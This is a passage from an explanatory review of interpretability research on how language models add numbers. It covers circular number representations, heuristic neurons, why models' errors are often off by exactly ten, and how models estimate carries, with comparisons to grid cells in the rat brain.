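These experiments also don't show which pathway fails more often without interference. When Zhou and colleagues tested other, undamaged models on the same kind of sum, most wrong answers had the right last digit. The answer was off by a multiple of ten in 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors, 73 per cent of Phi-2's, 87 per cent of PaLM-2's and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. BRI's errors in single-digit addition, by contrast, were all off by one.

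## How partial answers are combined, and which errors follow

An answer that is off by exactly ten has the right last digit. When a model gives 85 for 36 + 59, the ones-digit pathway probably worked, so the error came from the size estimate or from how the model combined the two. The model combines them in the scores it gives to possible answers, and simple arithmetic on those scores shows why errors of ten are so common.

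### Adding up the scores

Every component that writes to the residual stream can raise or lower the scores of hundreds of candidate answers by different amounts. The model's choice depends on the combined scores, so no component has to identify the answer on its own.

As an illustration, suppose a model represents the sum on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, as in the helix formula. Each circle adds

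cos(2π(n − s) / T)

to the score of candidate n, where s is the true sum and T is the period. A candidate gets 1 point if it has the same position on the circle as the true sum, and −1 if it is on the opposite side. For 36 + 59, the points are as follows.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
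| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

The circles single out 95 only when their scores are added together. The next-highest total is for 85, which scores the same as 95 on the three small circles and only 0.19 points lower on the large one. The total for the neighbouring number, 94, is almost 3 points lower than for 95. A small disturbance is therefore much more likely to produce 85 or 105 than 94 or 96.

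Without the circle for period 2, 94 would be only 0.88 points behind 95, while the gap between 95 and 85 would stay the same. This fits a result from Feucht and colleagues, who switched off two parity neurons in Llama and saw probability move to neighbouring answers. Real models may weight the circles unequally. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that circles with longer periods are generally larger in GPT-J's number vectors. If the weights in the scores followed the same pattern, the gap between 95 and 85 would widen.

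### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues searched four models for the components that supply these scores, and report mainly on Llama-3-8B. Their arithmetic circuit has a faithfulness F of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it supports the right answer almost as well as the whole model does. The circuit has few attention heads, and each copies information from one position to the equals sign. MLPs do most of the remaining computation. A probe could read the answer at the equals sign only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the MLPs in the second half of the model produce it.

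They then patched single neurons in those layers and ranked them by effect. The circuit gave correct answers when the researchers kept about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, and replaced the activity of all the others with its average. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation alone.

Many of the neurons responded to recognisable patterns, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. To classify each neuron, the researchers compared the prompts on which it contributed most to the correct answer with the prompts covered by a simple rule, or heuristic. If the overlap was greater than 60 per cent, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. By this standard, 91 per cent of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation were heuristic neurons. Some respond to both numbers and directly raise the scores of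 matching answers, while others respond to one number and pass information to later layers.

The figure of 91 per cent depends on a hand-compiled list of patterns, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, and a neuron may fit its rule only loosely. The ablations are stronger evidence. For each rule, the researchers switched off every neuron that implemented it, then tested the model on 100 prompts that matched the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and usually fell less on the others. Most answers stayed correct because several unrelated rules support each one, and because some neurons don't respond to every prompt that their rule covers.

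In another experiment, the researchers listed the rules that the numbers and result of a single prompt satisfied, then switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. A researcher who knows the rules can therefore predict which neurons a model needs for a particular sum.

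### Why some sums fail

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for why an undamaged model gets some sums wrong. One was that too few heuristic neurons match the prompt. The other was that the matching neurons fail to respond or add too little to the right answer's score.

To compare these explanations, the researchers sampled 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered wrongly. The wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. The total contribution of all the heuristic neurons to the right answer's score was slightly lower for the prompts that the model got wrong. The researchers conclude that weak support for the right answer is the main cause of failure.

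A forecaster can count the matching neurons from the numbers alone, before running the model, but this count would have rated the prompts the model got wrong as safer than the ones it got right. Total support differs in the expected direction, but measuring it requires running the model on the prompt, so it could help detect an error but not forecast one. Even for detection, the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers is slight and unlikely to separate individual prompts well.

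Both measures also leave out the competing answers. A neuron that favours results ending in 5 matches 36 + 59, but it supports 85 as much as 95, so it does not prevent an error of ten. This may be why prompts with more matching neurons were no less prone to error. A better measure would be the right answer's lead over its closest competitor. When the answer is a single token, though, anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can see how far its first choice is ahead of its second. Studying the neurons helps with forecasting only if it shows in advance where that lead will be small.

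### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the computation as one procedure instead of many rules. In the Clock algorithm, first identified in very small networks, a model adds two numbers by adding angles. On a circle with period T, the number a is at an angle of 360° × a/T. With a period of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. With a period of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

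Like Haiku's magnitude pathway, this procedure has no separate step for carrying, because the large circle turns by the full value of both numbers.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a few attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark support this account with patching experiments. Restoring 20 of the 448 attention heads to their activity on the correct prompt had 84 per cent of the effect of restoring all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carried the helices for the two numbers, five carried the helix for the sum, and four carried a mixture. Restoring 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95 per cent of the effect of restoring all 28.

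The researchers also inserted a helix for the sum at the equals sign. At some layers, this restored the right answer better than a general-purpose summary of the activity with three times as many dimensions. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to get 80 per cent of the prompts right. When the researchers replaced the input to those neurons with a formula made of linear and periodic terms, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

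They could not find the step that adds the angles. The model stores cosines and sines, and to get the cosine of a sum from these it would need something equivalent to

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which involves multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses an identity of this kind but were unable to isolate it. Small networks trained on remainders sometimes learn a different method, known as the Pizza algorithm, so a helix going in and a helix coming out don't prove that the model rotates anything in between. The researchers accept that the Clock may be one of several methods in the same model. They think that Llama-3.1-8B's multiplying neurons may be the reason why a helix fits its sums less well.

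### Adding months

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months of the year in a circle. But to find the month six months after August, it computes the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts that to February, rather than rotating the circle.

To locate this addition, Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces of the residual stream whose contents they could swap between prompts to change the answer predictably. For example, moving the "October" from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. These swaps worked almost every time just before the MLP in layer 18, but their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it, which suggests that this MLP combines the month with the number. Probes did not reliably detect a circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25. When they patched activity from "6+8=" into an unrelated question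 about months, the model tended to answer February.

The circles in layer 18 have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whether the inputs are months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, works through 6 + 8. On the circle with period 2, the remainders are 0 and 0, which add to 0. With period 5 they are 1 and 3, which add to 4. With period 10 they are 6 and 8, which add to 14 and wrap around to 4. The model does these small additions in parallel. Sums of 4, 14 and 24 would all fit the period-10 result, so the model also needs the circles with longer periods to identify 14.

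The 28 neurons that contribute most to this calculation make up 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. The errors in the second test were mostly on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

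The researchers also steered the model with probes trained only on sums. For "four months after March", the internal sum is 7, so moving the circles to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Changes of this kind worked across months, weekdays and hours. This is good evidence that the tasks share one representation, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, so Goodfire describes the evidence as compelling but incomplete.

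When Feucht and colleagues patched the August question into an ordinary addition, 114 became more likely as well as 14. They suggest that the model never needs the hundreds when it works with months. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and a model with only these circles could not tell them apart.

Goodfire suggests that models need small circles because large ones are imprecise, and relates this to Weber's law. The comparison is loose, because under Weber's law 96 and 97 are harder to tell apart than 16 and 17. If the noise is the same all the way round a circle, the two pairs are equally hard to tell apart.

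### One algorithm or many rules

The heuristic and rotation descriptions overlap. One of the parity neurons in Llama, which responds when an even and an odd number produce an odd sum, is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms and also part of a circle with period 2. Neurons with longer periods also fit both descriptions. Each neuron in a cluster pushes the activity in a fixed direction on its circle, and for "four hours after 18:00" these pushes add up to a direction close to the position of 22. A rotation can therefore consist of several neurons that each respond to a simple pattern.

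A true rotation should work equally well for every pair of numbers in its range, whereas a collection of rules may fail on some pairs that are hard to predict. The reuse of the same neurons for sums, months and hours favours a general procedure, since memorising separate facts for each task would not require shared neurons. The regularity of GPT-J's neurons also supports a general procedure.

On the other side, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that don't respond to every prompt their rule covers, as would be expected if the rules had gaps. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, using saved copies from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually, and at each stage, those that would remain at the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution. They saw no sign of a general method replacing an earlier set of rules.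 But a network could also build up a rotation gradually, so this evidence doesn't settle whether the model uses one.

The neuron counts are also hard to compare. Feucht and colleagues reduced only layer 18, to 28 neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues reduced every layer in the second half of the model at once and needed about 200 neurons in each. Layer 18 may hold a compact addition step whose output many later neurons convert into scores.

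On balance, the evidence suggests that models do arithmetic with many rules, whose patterns are mostly ranges and repeating cycles, and that together these rules approximate a rotation. If so, the periods the rules share determine what kind of error a model makes, and the uneven strength of individual neurons affects which sums it gets wrong. Researchers can describe the periods in a few lines, but nobody has an equally short description of the unevenness.

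### Why errors come in tens

The following calculation uses a simplified model to work out the kind of error. It is an illustration with a noise level chosen for convenience, not a measurement of any language model.

Suppose a model computes the last digit of a sum exactly, getting 5, but has only a noisy estimate of the sum's size. It outputs the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate. The possible answers are ten apart, so if the true sum is 95, any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the right answer. An estimate of 89 gives 85, and one of 101 gives 105. In general, the answer is right if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, and wrong by exactly ten if the estimate misses by between 5 and 15.

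Now let the estimate follow a bell curve around the true sum, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent of that sum, as Weber's law would require. The probability of a wrong answer is

P = 2 × (1 − Φ(5 / 0.02s))

where s is the true sum and Φ is, as before, the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations.

| True sum | Standard deviation | Off by exactly 10 | Off by 20 or more |
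|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.9 | 0.85% | almost never |
| 145 | 2.9 | 8.5% | almost never |
| 195 | 3.9 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 295 | 5.9 | 39% | 1% |
| 495 | 9.9 | 48% | 13% |

Raising the sum from 95 to 195 makes an error more than 20 times as likely, although both can be sums of two-digit numbers. If the noise stayed at 1.9 for every sum, the error rate would be 0.85 per cent throughout. Counting errors of ten for sums of different sizes can therefore test the first prediction, that noise grows with the number, without looking inside the model. The prediction also distinguishes between addition problems of equal length, though a table of past errors might reveal the same trend.

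If the estimate is accurate, a wrong last digit causes an error of at most 5, because some number with that ending always lies within 5 of the estimate. For an estimate of exactly 95, the closest number ending in 8 is 98, and the closest ending in 1 is 91. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave these two answers when researchers suppressed parts of its ones-digit pathway. The limit also matches the errors of less than 6 that Zhou and colleagues produced in GPT-2-XL by filtering fast waves out of the attention layers.

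### Comparison with published errors

Zhou and colleagues provide some support for the bell curve. When they kept only the slowest wave in GPT-2-XL, with a period of 520, the model's answers scattered around the right one in roughly this shape and were exactly right about 3.5 per cent of the time. That accuracy implies a standard deviation of about 11, so this wave would be too imprecise to pick out the right number even with the correct last digit. Waves with intermediate periods have to narrow the estimate. When they kept only the wave with period 2, the model got the parity of the sum right 99.6 per cent of the time.

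They also showed how much digit information helps a network. GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights, reached only 54 per cent accuracy when they trained it on addition from scratch. When they started it with fixed number vectors from a model already trained on text, it reached 100 per cent in all five attempts.

GPT-J's errors only partly match the illustration. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were ten too small and 27.9 per cent were ten too large. GPT-J got 19.5 per cent of the sums wrong, and more than half of those wrong outputs were numbers, so it was off by ten on at least 7 per cent of all sums. In the simplified model, that rate requires a standard deviation of about 2.8. The straight line in GPT-J's number vectors would give about 2.2, which is fairly close for such a rough comparison.

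But symmetrical noise can't explain why errors of −10 were so much more common than errors of +10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's scores for all possible answers to each sum and found that it almost always sloped downwards, favouring smaller answers. In the earlier illustration, 85 was only 0.19 points behind 95, so even a slight downward slope of 0.02 points per unit would put 85 ahead.

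They think this slope also explains why GPT-J makes most of its errors on large numbers. That is less convincing, because the same slope would favour 20 over 30 as much as 140 over 150. Another possible cause is noise that grows with the sum. Errors of +10 should become more common as the sum grows if noise is the cause, but not if the slope is.

An answer can also be ten too small because of a missed carry, as with the patient BRI. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries caused GPT-J's errors. If they did, the last digits of the two numbers should add up to 10 or more especially often when the answer is ten too small. They found no significant difference between these errors and the others, and ruled out carrying as the cause. A missed carry also couldn't explain the answers that were ten too large. In a study of frontier models from early 2024, Singh and Strouse found no clear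 relationship between accuracy and the number of carries.

GPT-J then converts the helix into scores for the possible answers. The 693 neurons with the strongest direct effect on these scores typically raise and lower them in regular cycles, and the most common main period in the final scores is 10. The numbers ten above and ten below the right answer therefore score highly on almost every sum. A person and a model can both be off by ten, the person because they skipped a step and the model because it scored a wrong candidate slightly above the right one, so you can't identify the cause from the wrong answer alone.

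The pattern is different when there are more numbers to add. When Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B with seven numbers, many answers were off by exactly 100, and they report a similar trend for GPT-4o with 20 numbers. A noisy estimate that often missed by 100 would also miss by 30 or 70, so errors of exactly 100 suggest that a separate code for the hundreds digit went wrong. Errors of ten could also arise without an estimate, if a model stores the tens digit on its own circle and moves it by one position. Checking whether errors depend on size would also help distinguish these explanations, because a tens digit has no obvious reason to be wrong more often at 195 than at 145.

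All of this applies to short sums that a model answers in one step. With very long numbers, Bie and colleagues count other errors, in which a model misaligns the numbers or misjudges a carry.

### Remainder codes in grid cells

Some animals' brains appear to use a similar code for position. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex. As a rat moves around, each grid cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular triangular pattern, so one cell's firing gives little information about where the rat is. Neighbouring cells have the same spacing but fire at different points within the pattern. Together they indicate the rat's position within one repeat of the pattern, but not which repeat the rat is in.

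*What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) treats this as a code made of remainders. In one dimension, a group of cells with spacing λ encodes the position x as x mod λ. Two groups with spacings of 3 and 4 can distinguish 12 positions, because the pair of remainders repeats only after 12 steps. The paper calculates that twelve groups with spacings between 30 and 74 centimetres, each precise to a fifth of its spacing, can cover a range of about 2 kilometres at a resolution of 6 centimetres.

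They also point out that such a code can add without carrying, because no group needs information from another. With spacings of 7, 6 and 5, the number 97 has remainders 6, 1 and 2, and the number 4 has remainders 4, 4 and 4. Adding each pair and going round the circle where necessary gives 3, 5 and 1, the remainders of 101. A rat could update its estimate of its position in this way as it moves, and the circles in the Clock algorithm and in layer 18 of Llama work on the same principle.

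In this code, a small error in one group can move the decoded position a long way. With spacings of 15, 17, 19 and 22, position 200 has remainders 5, 13, 10 and 2. If the 10 becomes 11, the position that fits all four remainders is 22,640. In the simulations in *Advantages and detection of phase coding in the absence of rhythmicity*, 200 grid cells in five groups located an animal in a space about 50 metres long with a median error of less than 2 centimetres, but small errors within groups occasionally made the estimate wrong by 50 centimetres or more.

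When a noisy estimate is combined with an exact last digit, a tiny difference in the estimate can change the answer by ten. If the last digit is 5, an estimate of 90.1 gives 95 and one of 89.9 gives 85. Language models' errors are more orderly than those of grid cells because the models' periods fit inside one another. Every cycle of 10 contains whole cycles of 2 and 5, so the short periods determine the last digit and the longer ones determine the size. Grid spacings are all of similar length and don't divide each other evenly. Each group of grid cells therefore carries information about both small and large distances, and Fiete and colleagues expect damage to a few groups to affect navigation at all scales.

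Brains may have ways to prevent these jumps. Mosheiff and Burak (2019), in *Velocity coupling of grid cell modules enables stable embedding*, compare the groups to meshing gears because the groups can encode a long distance only if they move together. They propose connections that make each group's movement influence the others, so that noise can't push one group out of alignment. *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated* describes another proposal, in which the hippocampus computes the position from all the groups and sends back corrections.

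Spare capacity can also help correct errors. If the rat in the example never goes beyond position 250, any two of the four remainders are enough to locate it. The position 22,640 is then obviously wrong, and leaving out the faulty remainder gives the correct position, 200. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest looking for similar error-correcting codes in language models.

Llama's extra circles may already make errors of ten less likely. On a circle with period 20, 85 and 95 are on opposite sides. Adding circles with periods of 20 and 50 to the earlier illustration gives 95 a total of 6 points and 85 only 3.12, so the gap grows from 0.19 points to almost 3. The closest competing answers within range would then be 20 away, at 3.50 points. This might help explain why Llama-3.1-8B makes far fewer errors on two-digit sums than GPT-J, whose neurons mostly follow periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. But Llama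 is also a newer model with different training, so the comparison is weak evidence. A better test would be to switch off Llama's neurons for period 20 and see whether errors of ten become more common.

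## Carrying: a continuous quantity turned into a whole number

GPT-J and Llama 3 output the answer to a two-digit sum as a single token. A model that writes one digit at a time has to compute whether 47 + 55 reaches 100 before it writes the first digit of the answer to 147 + 255.

### Why the direction of writing matters

Writing a sum from the right makes carrying easy because each finished digit shows whether there was a carry. If the units are 7 and 5 and the model has just written 2, there must have been a carry, since 2 is smaller than 7. The model can then work out the next digit from that column's digits and the carry. A model that writes from the left can't use this method because it writes each digit before the ones to its right.

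*The Confidence Shortcut* compares two orders of writing the digits of an answer in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that can fill them in in any order. Each of the 200 test sums contained 28 consecutive columns in which the digits added up to 9, so a carry could travel a long way to the left. LLaDA got 8.5 per cent of the sums wrong when it wrote the digit it was most confident about first, and none wrong when it had to start from the right. The weights were the same both times, so the order of writing must have caused the errors.

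### Looking one column ahead

Most language models can't choose the order in which they write digits. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that these models estimate the carry by looking only at the next column to the right. They tested Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models, all of which write one digit at a time, on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers. When a model was about to write the hundreds digit of a two-number sum, a probe could read the answer's tens digit from the model's activity fairly well, but its accuracy on the units digit never exceeded 24 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

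Under the rule, the carry into column i is one of two values, chosen at random:

⌊rᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋  or  ⌊(rᵢ₋₁ + m) / 10⌋

Here rᵢ₋₁ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, and m is the largest carry that could enter that column. For a sum of two numbers, m is 1.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13. The two values are ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋, which are both 1, so the rule gives the correct first digit, 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9. The two values are ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1, so the rule gives the wrong first digit, 3, half of the time.

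Adding more numbers makes the rule less reliable, because m grows and more raw sums become ambiguous. With four numbers, m is 3, and the rule is a guess whenever the raw sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate the rule's accuracy by giving every possible raw sum equal weight. But when two random digits are added, a raw sum of 9 is ten times as likely as 0. If all digits are equally likely, so are all last digits of the raw sum, and the rule's accuracy for k numbers (k ≤ 10) is 1 − (k − 1)/20. The table gives the accuracy for the first digit of the answer under both weightings, in per cent.

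| Numbers added | Equal weight for each raw sum | Random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 90 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 80 |
| 8 | 66.4 | 65 |
| 10 | 55.5 | 55 |

With two numbers, Gemma-2-2B got the first digit right 92.2 per cent of the time, Mistral 94.0 per cent and Gemma-2-9B 98.8 per cent. With more numbers, the models' accuracy fell along nearly the same curve as the rule's, though it dropped further below that curve with eight or more numbers. Baeumel and colleagues call the rule an upper bound on what the models can do, but Gemma-2-9B exceeds it with two numbers, by either calculation.

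### Information from further right

A more detailed test used five sets of 100 two-number sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. These are the percentages of correct hundreds digits.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Units carry, but tens don't | 236 + 125 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
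| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77 | 68 | 94 |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 75 | 80 |

The errors are concentrated where the rule can't determine the carry, which is good evidence that the next column matters most. (Bie and colleagues find close carry errors in frontier models as well.) An intervention on Gemma-2-9B by Baeumel and colleagues supports this. They took the activity of the neurons for the tens digit from 347 + 482, where the tens carry, and inserted it into 347 + 231. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 50 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 49.

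However, the last two rows do not fit a strict limit of one column. A model with no information about the units could not distinguish 246 + 155 from 256 + 142. If it carried in 70 per cent of such cases, it would get 70 per cent of the first kind right and 30 per cent of the second. The two scores would add up to 100 whatever the proportion. They add up to 148 for Mistral, 143 for Gemma-2-2B and 174 for Gemma-2-9B, so all three models must be using some information from the units.

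The models also seem to use an estimate of size after a mistake. If a model starts its answer to 246 + 155 (correctly 401) with a 3, it tends to end up with 391 rather than 301, which makes the error 10 instead of 100. If it starts its answer to 256 + 142 (correctly 398) with a 4, it often gives 400.

Llama 3 writes three digits per token, so it can usually get these sums right in one step. With six-digit numbers, it has to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three, so the same difficulty returns. The 70-billion-parameter version got the thousands digit right 79 per cent of the time when there were no carries, 67 per cent when the hundreds produced a carry by themselves, and 48 per cent when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds.

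### The carry potential

If a model has some information about the digits further right, but not enough to be certain of the carry, it may be estimating the carry as a continuous quantity. Wen and colleagues develop this idea in *The Shape of Addition* using Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They gave the model 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded its activity before each digit of the answer. They stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so that no recorded error could result from an earlier one.

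Their central quantity is the carry potential. If Vᵢ is the carry potential of column i, then

Vᵢ = rᵢ₋₁/10 + rᵢ₋₂/100 + … + r₀/10ⁱ  and  cᵢ = ⌊Vᵢ⌋

A simpler way to get the same value is to add the part of each number to the right of the column and divide the sum by the column's place value. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, those parts are 47 and 55. They add up to 102, so the potential is 1.02 and the carry is 1. For 123 + 392 + 136, the parts add up to 151, so the potential is 1.51 and the carry is again 1.

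The carry is the same in both cases, but 1.02 is much closer to the point where it would change. Wen and colleagues propose that the model has only a noisy estimate of the potential and rounds it down to get the carry. They call this the noisy quantization model, quantization being the conversion of a continuous quantity into one of a fixed set of values. The estimate is

V̂ = V + ε

where ε is random noise from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If V is 1.02 and the noise is −0.03, the estimate is 0.99, and the model misses the carry. If V is 0.98 and the noise is +0.03, it adds a carry that should not be there.

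Let f be the fractional part of the potential, and let Q(x) be the share of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above its centre. The probability of a wrong carry is then

P = Q(f/σ) + Q((1 − f)/σ)

The first term is the risk of falling below the whole number underneath, and the second is the risk of reaching the one above. Wen and colleagues fitted this formula to Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors and got σ ≈ 0.05. With that value:

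- At f = 0.02, the first term is Q(0.4) and the second is negligible, so the error rate is about 34 per cent.
- At f = 0.1, the first term is Q(2), and the error rate is about 2 per cent.
- At f = 0.5, both terms are Q(10), and errors almost never happen.

The curve is symmetrical, so an error is as likely at a potential of 1.98 as at 2.02. The predicted error rate is high near each whole number and almost zero in between. The observed errors followed this pattern, with an R² of 0.80. The formula doesn't apply to potentials just above zero, where there is no carry to miss.

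The fit describes where errors occur better than how many there are. With random digits, fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and averaging the formula over that range gives an error rate of about 4 per cent per digit. But in a later experiment with the same kind of sum, Qwen3-4B got nearly 14 per cent of digits wrong, and 93 per cent of those were off by one. The noise may vary between columns, in which case a single σ can't describe them all.

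### Comparing the two accounts

The lookahead rule and the noisy estimate agree on many sums, but not all. The table shows how often each would give a wrong first digit, assuming a noise level of 0.05.

| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Carry potential | Lookahead rule | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | almost never |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 147 + 252 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
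| 150 + 240 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 149 + 249 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |

Comparing the sums in the last two rows would be a good test, because the accounts differ on which one a model is more likely to get wrong. Neither paper reports this comparison. Only a few of the sums where the units carry but the tens don't are like 149 + 249, so the noisy estimate predicts about 2 errors in 100. The three models made 0, 4 and 1 errors.

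The sums whose tens add up to 9 are more informative. With random digits and a noise level of 0.05, the formula predicts 69 per cent accuracy when the units carry and 76 per cent when they don't. Gemma-2-2B scored 68 and 75 per cent. The close match is partly luck, since the noise level comes from a different model adding three numbers. Gemma-2-9B scored 94 and 80 per cent, so it must have less noise and also, as Baeumel and colleagues suggest, a tendency to carry in uncertain cases, which the formula does not include. Still, unlike the lookahead rule, the noisy estimate explains why all three models do better than guessing.

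It also explains why the rule is such a good approximation. Adding 1 to the next column's raw sum changes the potential by 0.1, twice the noise. Adding 1 to the raw sum of the column after that changes it by only 0.01, a fifth of the noise, and the third column has practically no effect. A noise level of 0.05 therefore limits the lookahead to a little more than one column.

### Reading the carry from the model

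Wen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-4B's final layer at the fifth digit of the answer. They balanced the data separately for each quantity.

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model outputs | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column's raw sum | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the output is correct | 82.4% |

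The raw sum is easy to read even though many of the outputs are wrong. In a separate test where half the outputs were wrong, a probe identified the raw sum, from 0 to 27, 89 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model usually adds the digits in a column correctly and makes its mistakes with the carry. Accuracy is lowest for whether the output is correct, as one would expect if answers approach a whole number gradually, with no sharp boundary between right and wrong.

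In a two-dimensional map of the same activity, the vectors form ten clusters, one for each output digit, and within each cluster they are grouped by carry. Columns with the same raw sum form a strand that runs through neighbouring clusters. For a raw sum of 1, the strand passes through the clusters for 1, 2 and 3 as the carry goes from 0 to 2. Vectors lie along each strand in order of their carry potential, and wrong answers are mostly in the gaps between clusters. Such maps can distort distances, but Wen and colleagues found the same order when they measured distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space.

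Both the raw sum and the carry become readable at about layer 24 of 36. The model apparently computes these two parts of each digit in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the size and last digit of a short sum.

### Attempts to control the carry

To test whether this arrangement affects the answer, Wen and colleagues steered the model along one strand. They took columns whose raw sum ends in 3 and computed the direction from the average vector for a correct 4 (carry 1) to the average vector for a correct 5 (carry 2). They measured how far they had to push four examples in that direction to change the output.

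| Potential | Correct digit | Output | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two wrong answers, whose potentials are close to 2, were easier to change than the two right ones. This is weaker evidence for a carry signal than it seems, because the chosen direction leads from outputs of 4 to outputs of 5. In the final layer, any such direction will raise the score of 5 relative to 4, whether or not it is related to carrying. The wrong answers may have been easier to change just because their scores for 4 and 5 were similar.

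Stricter attempts to change the carry in another model mostly failed. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied versions of Olmo-3-7B from different stages of training as they worked through additions in writing. Probes could read the carries from the model's activity. Dalton then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 in sums where this should change only one digit of the answer. Shifting the activity along the probes' directions did not control the carry. Learning which part of the activity to swap between two sums produced the intended answer in 1.6 per cent of 64 cases in an early version of the model and 12.5 per cent in the final one. Swapping the activity at eight positions in layer 27 never produced the intended answer.

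These failures don't rule out a carry signal. As Dalton notes, the signal may be spread out or have a more complicated form, or the interventions may have been in the wrong place. The model was also writing out its steps, so it may have recovered the original carry from its own text. For now, the evidence that researchers can read a carry from models is stronger than the evidence that they can isolate and change it.

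### Correcting wrong digits

Wen and colleagues also used their probes to correct answers as the model wrote them. Before each digit, one probe estimates the last digit of the raw sum and another estimates the carry potential. The method then lists the carries that are plausible within a tolerance of 0.1. Suppose the estimates are 5 for the last digit and 1.04 for the potential. The true potential could be from 0.94 to 1.14, so the carry could be 0 or 1 and the digit 5 or 6. If the model is about to write either of these digits, the method leaves it alone. If the model is about to write 8, the method rounds 1.04 down to a carry of 1, adds it to 5, and writes 6 instead.

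This dual-stream correction raised the share of correct digits from 86.26 to 89.56 per cent. It fixed 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged. The share of completely correct answers rose from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. With no tolerance, the method fixed 44 per cent of the wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that only 23.2 per cent of answers were completely correct. One would expect this if the probe's reading is also unreliable near whole numbers.

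To find out which signal caused more of the errors, the researchers replaced each probe's reading in turn with the true value, again with no tolerance. With both probes, 86.7 per cent of digits were correct. Supplying the true raw sum raised this to 90.5 per cent, and supplying the true carry instead raised it to 96.0 per cent. The carry is therefore the weaker signal as read by these probes, though a better carry probe might narrow the gap.

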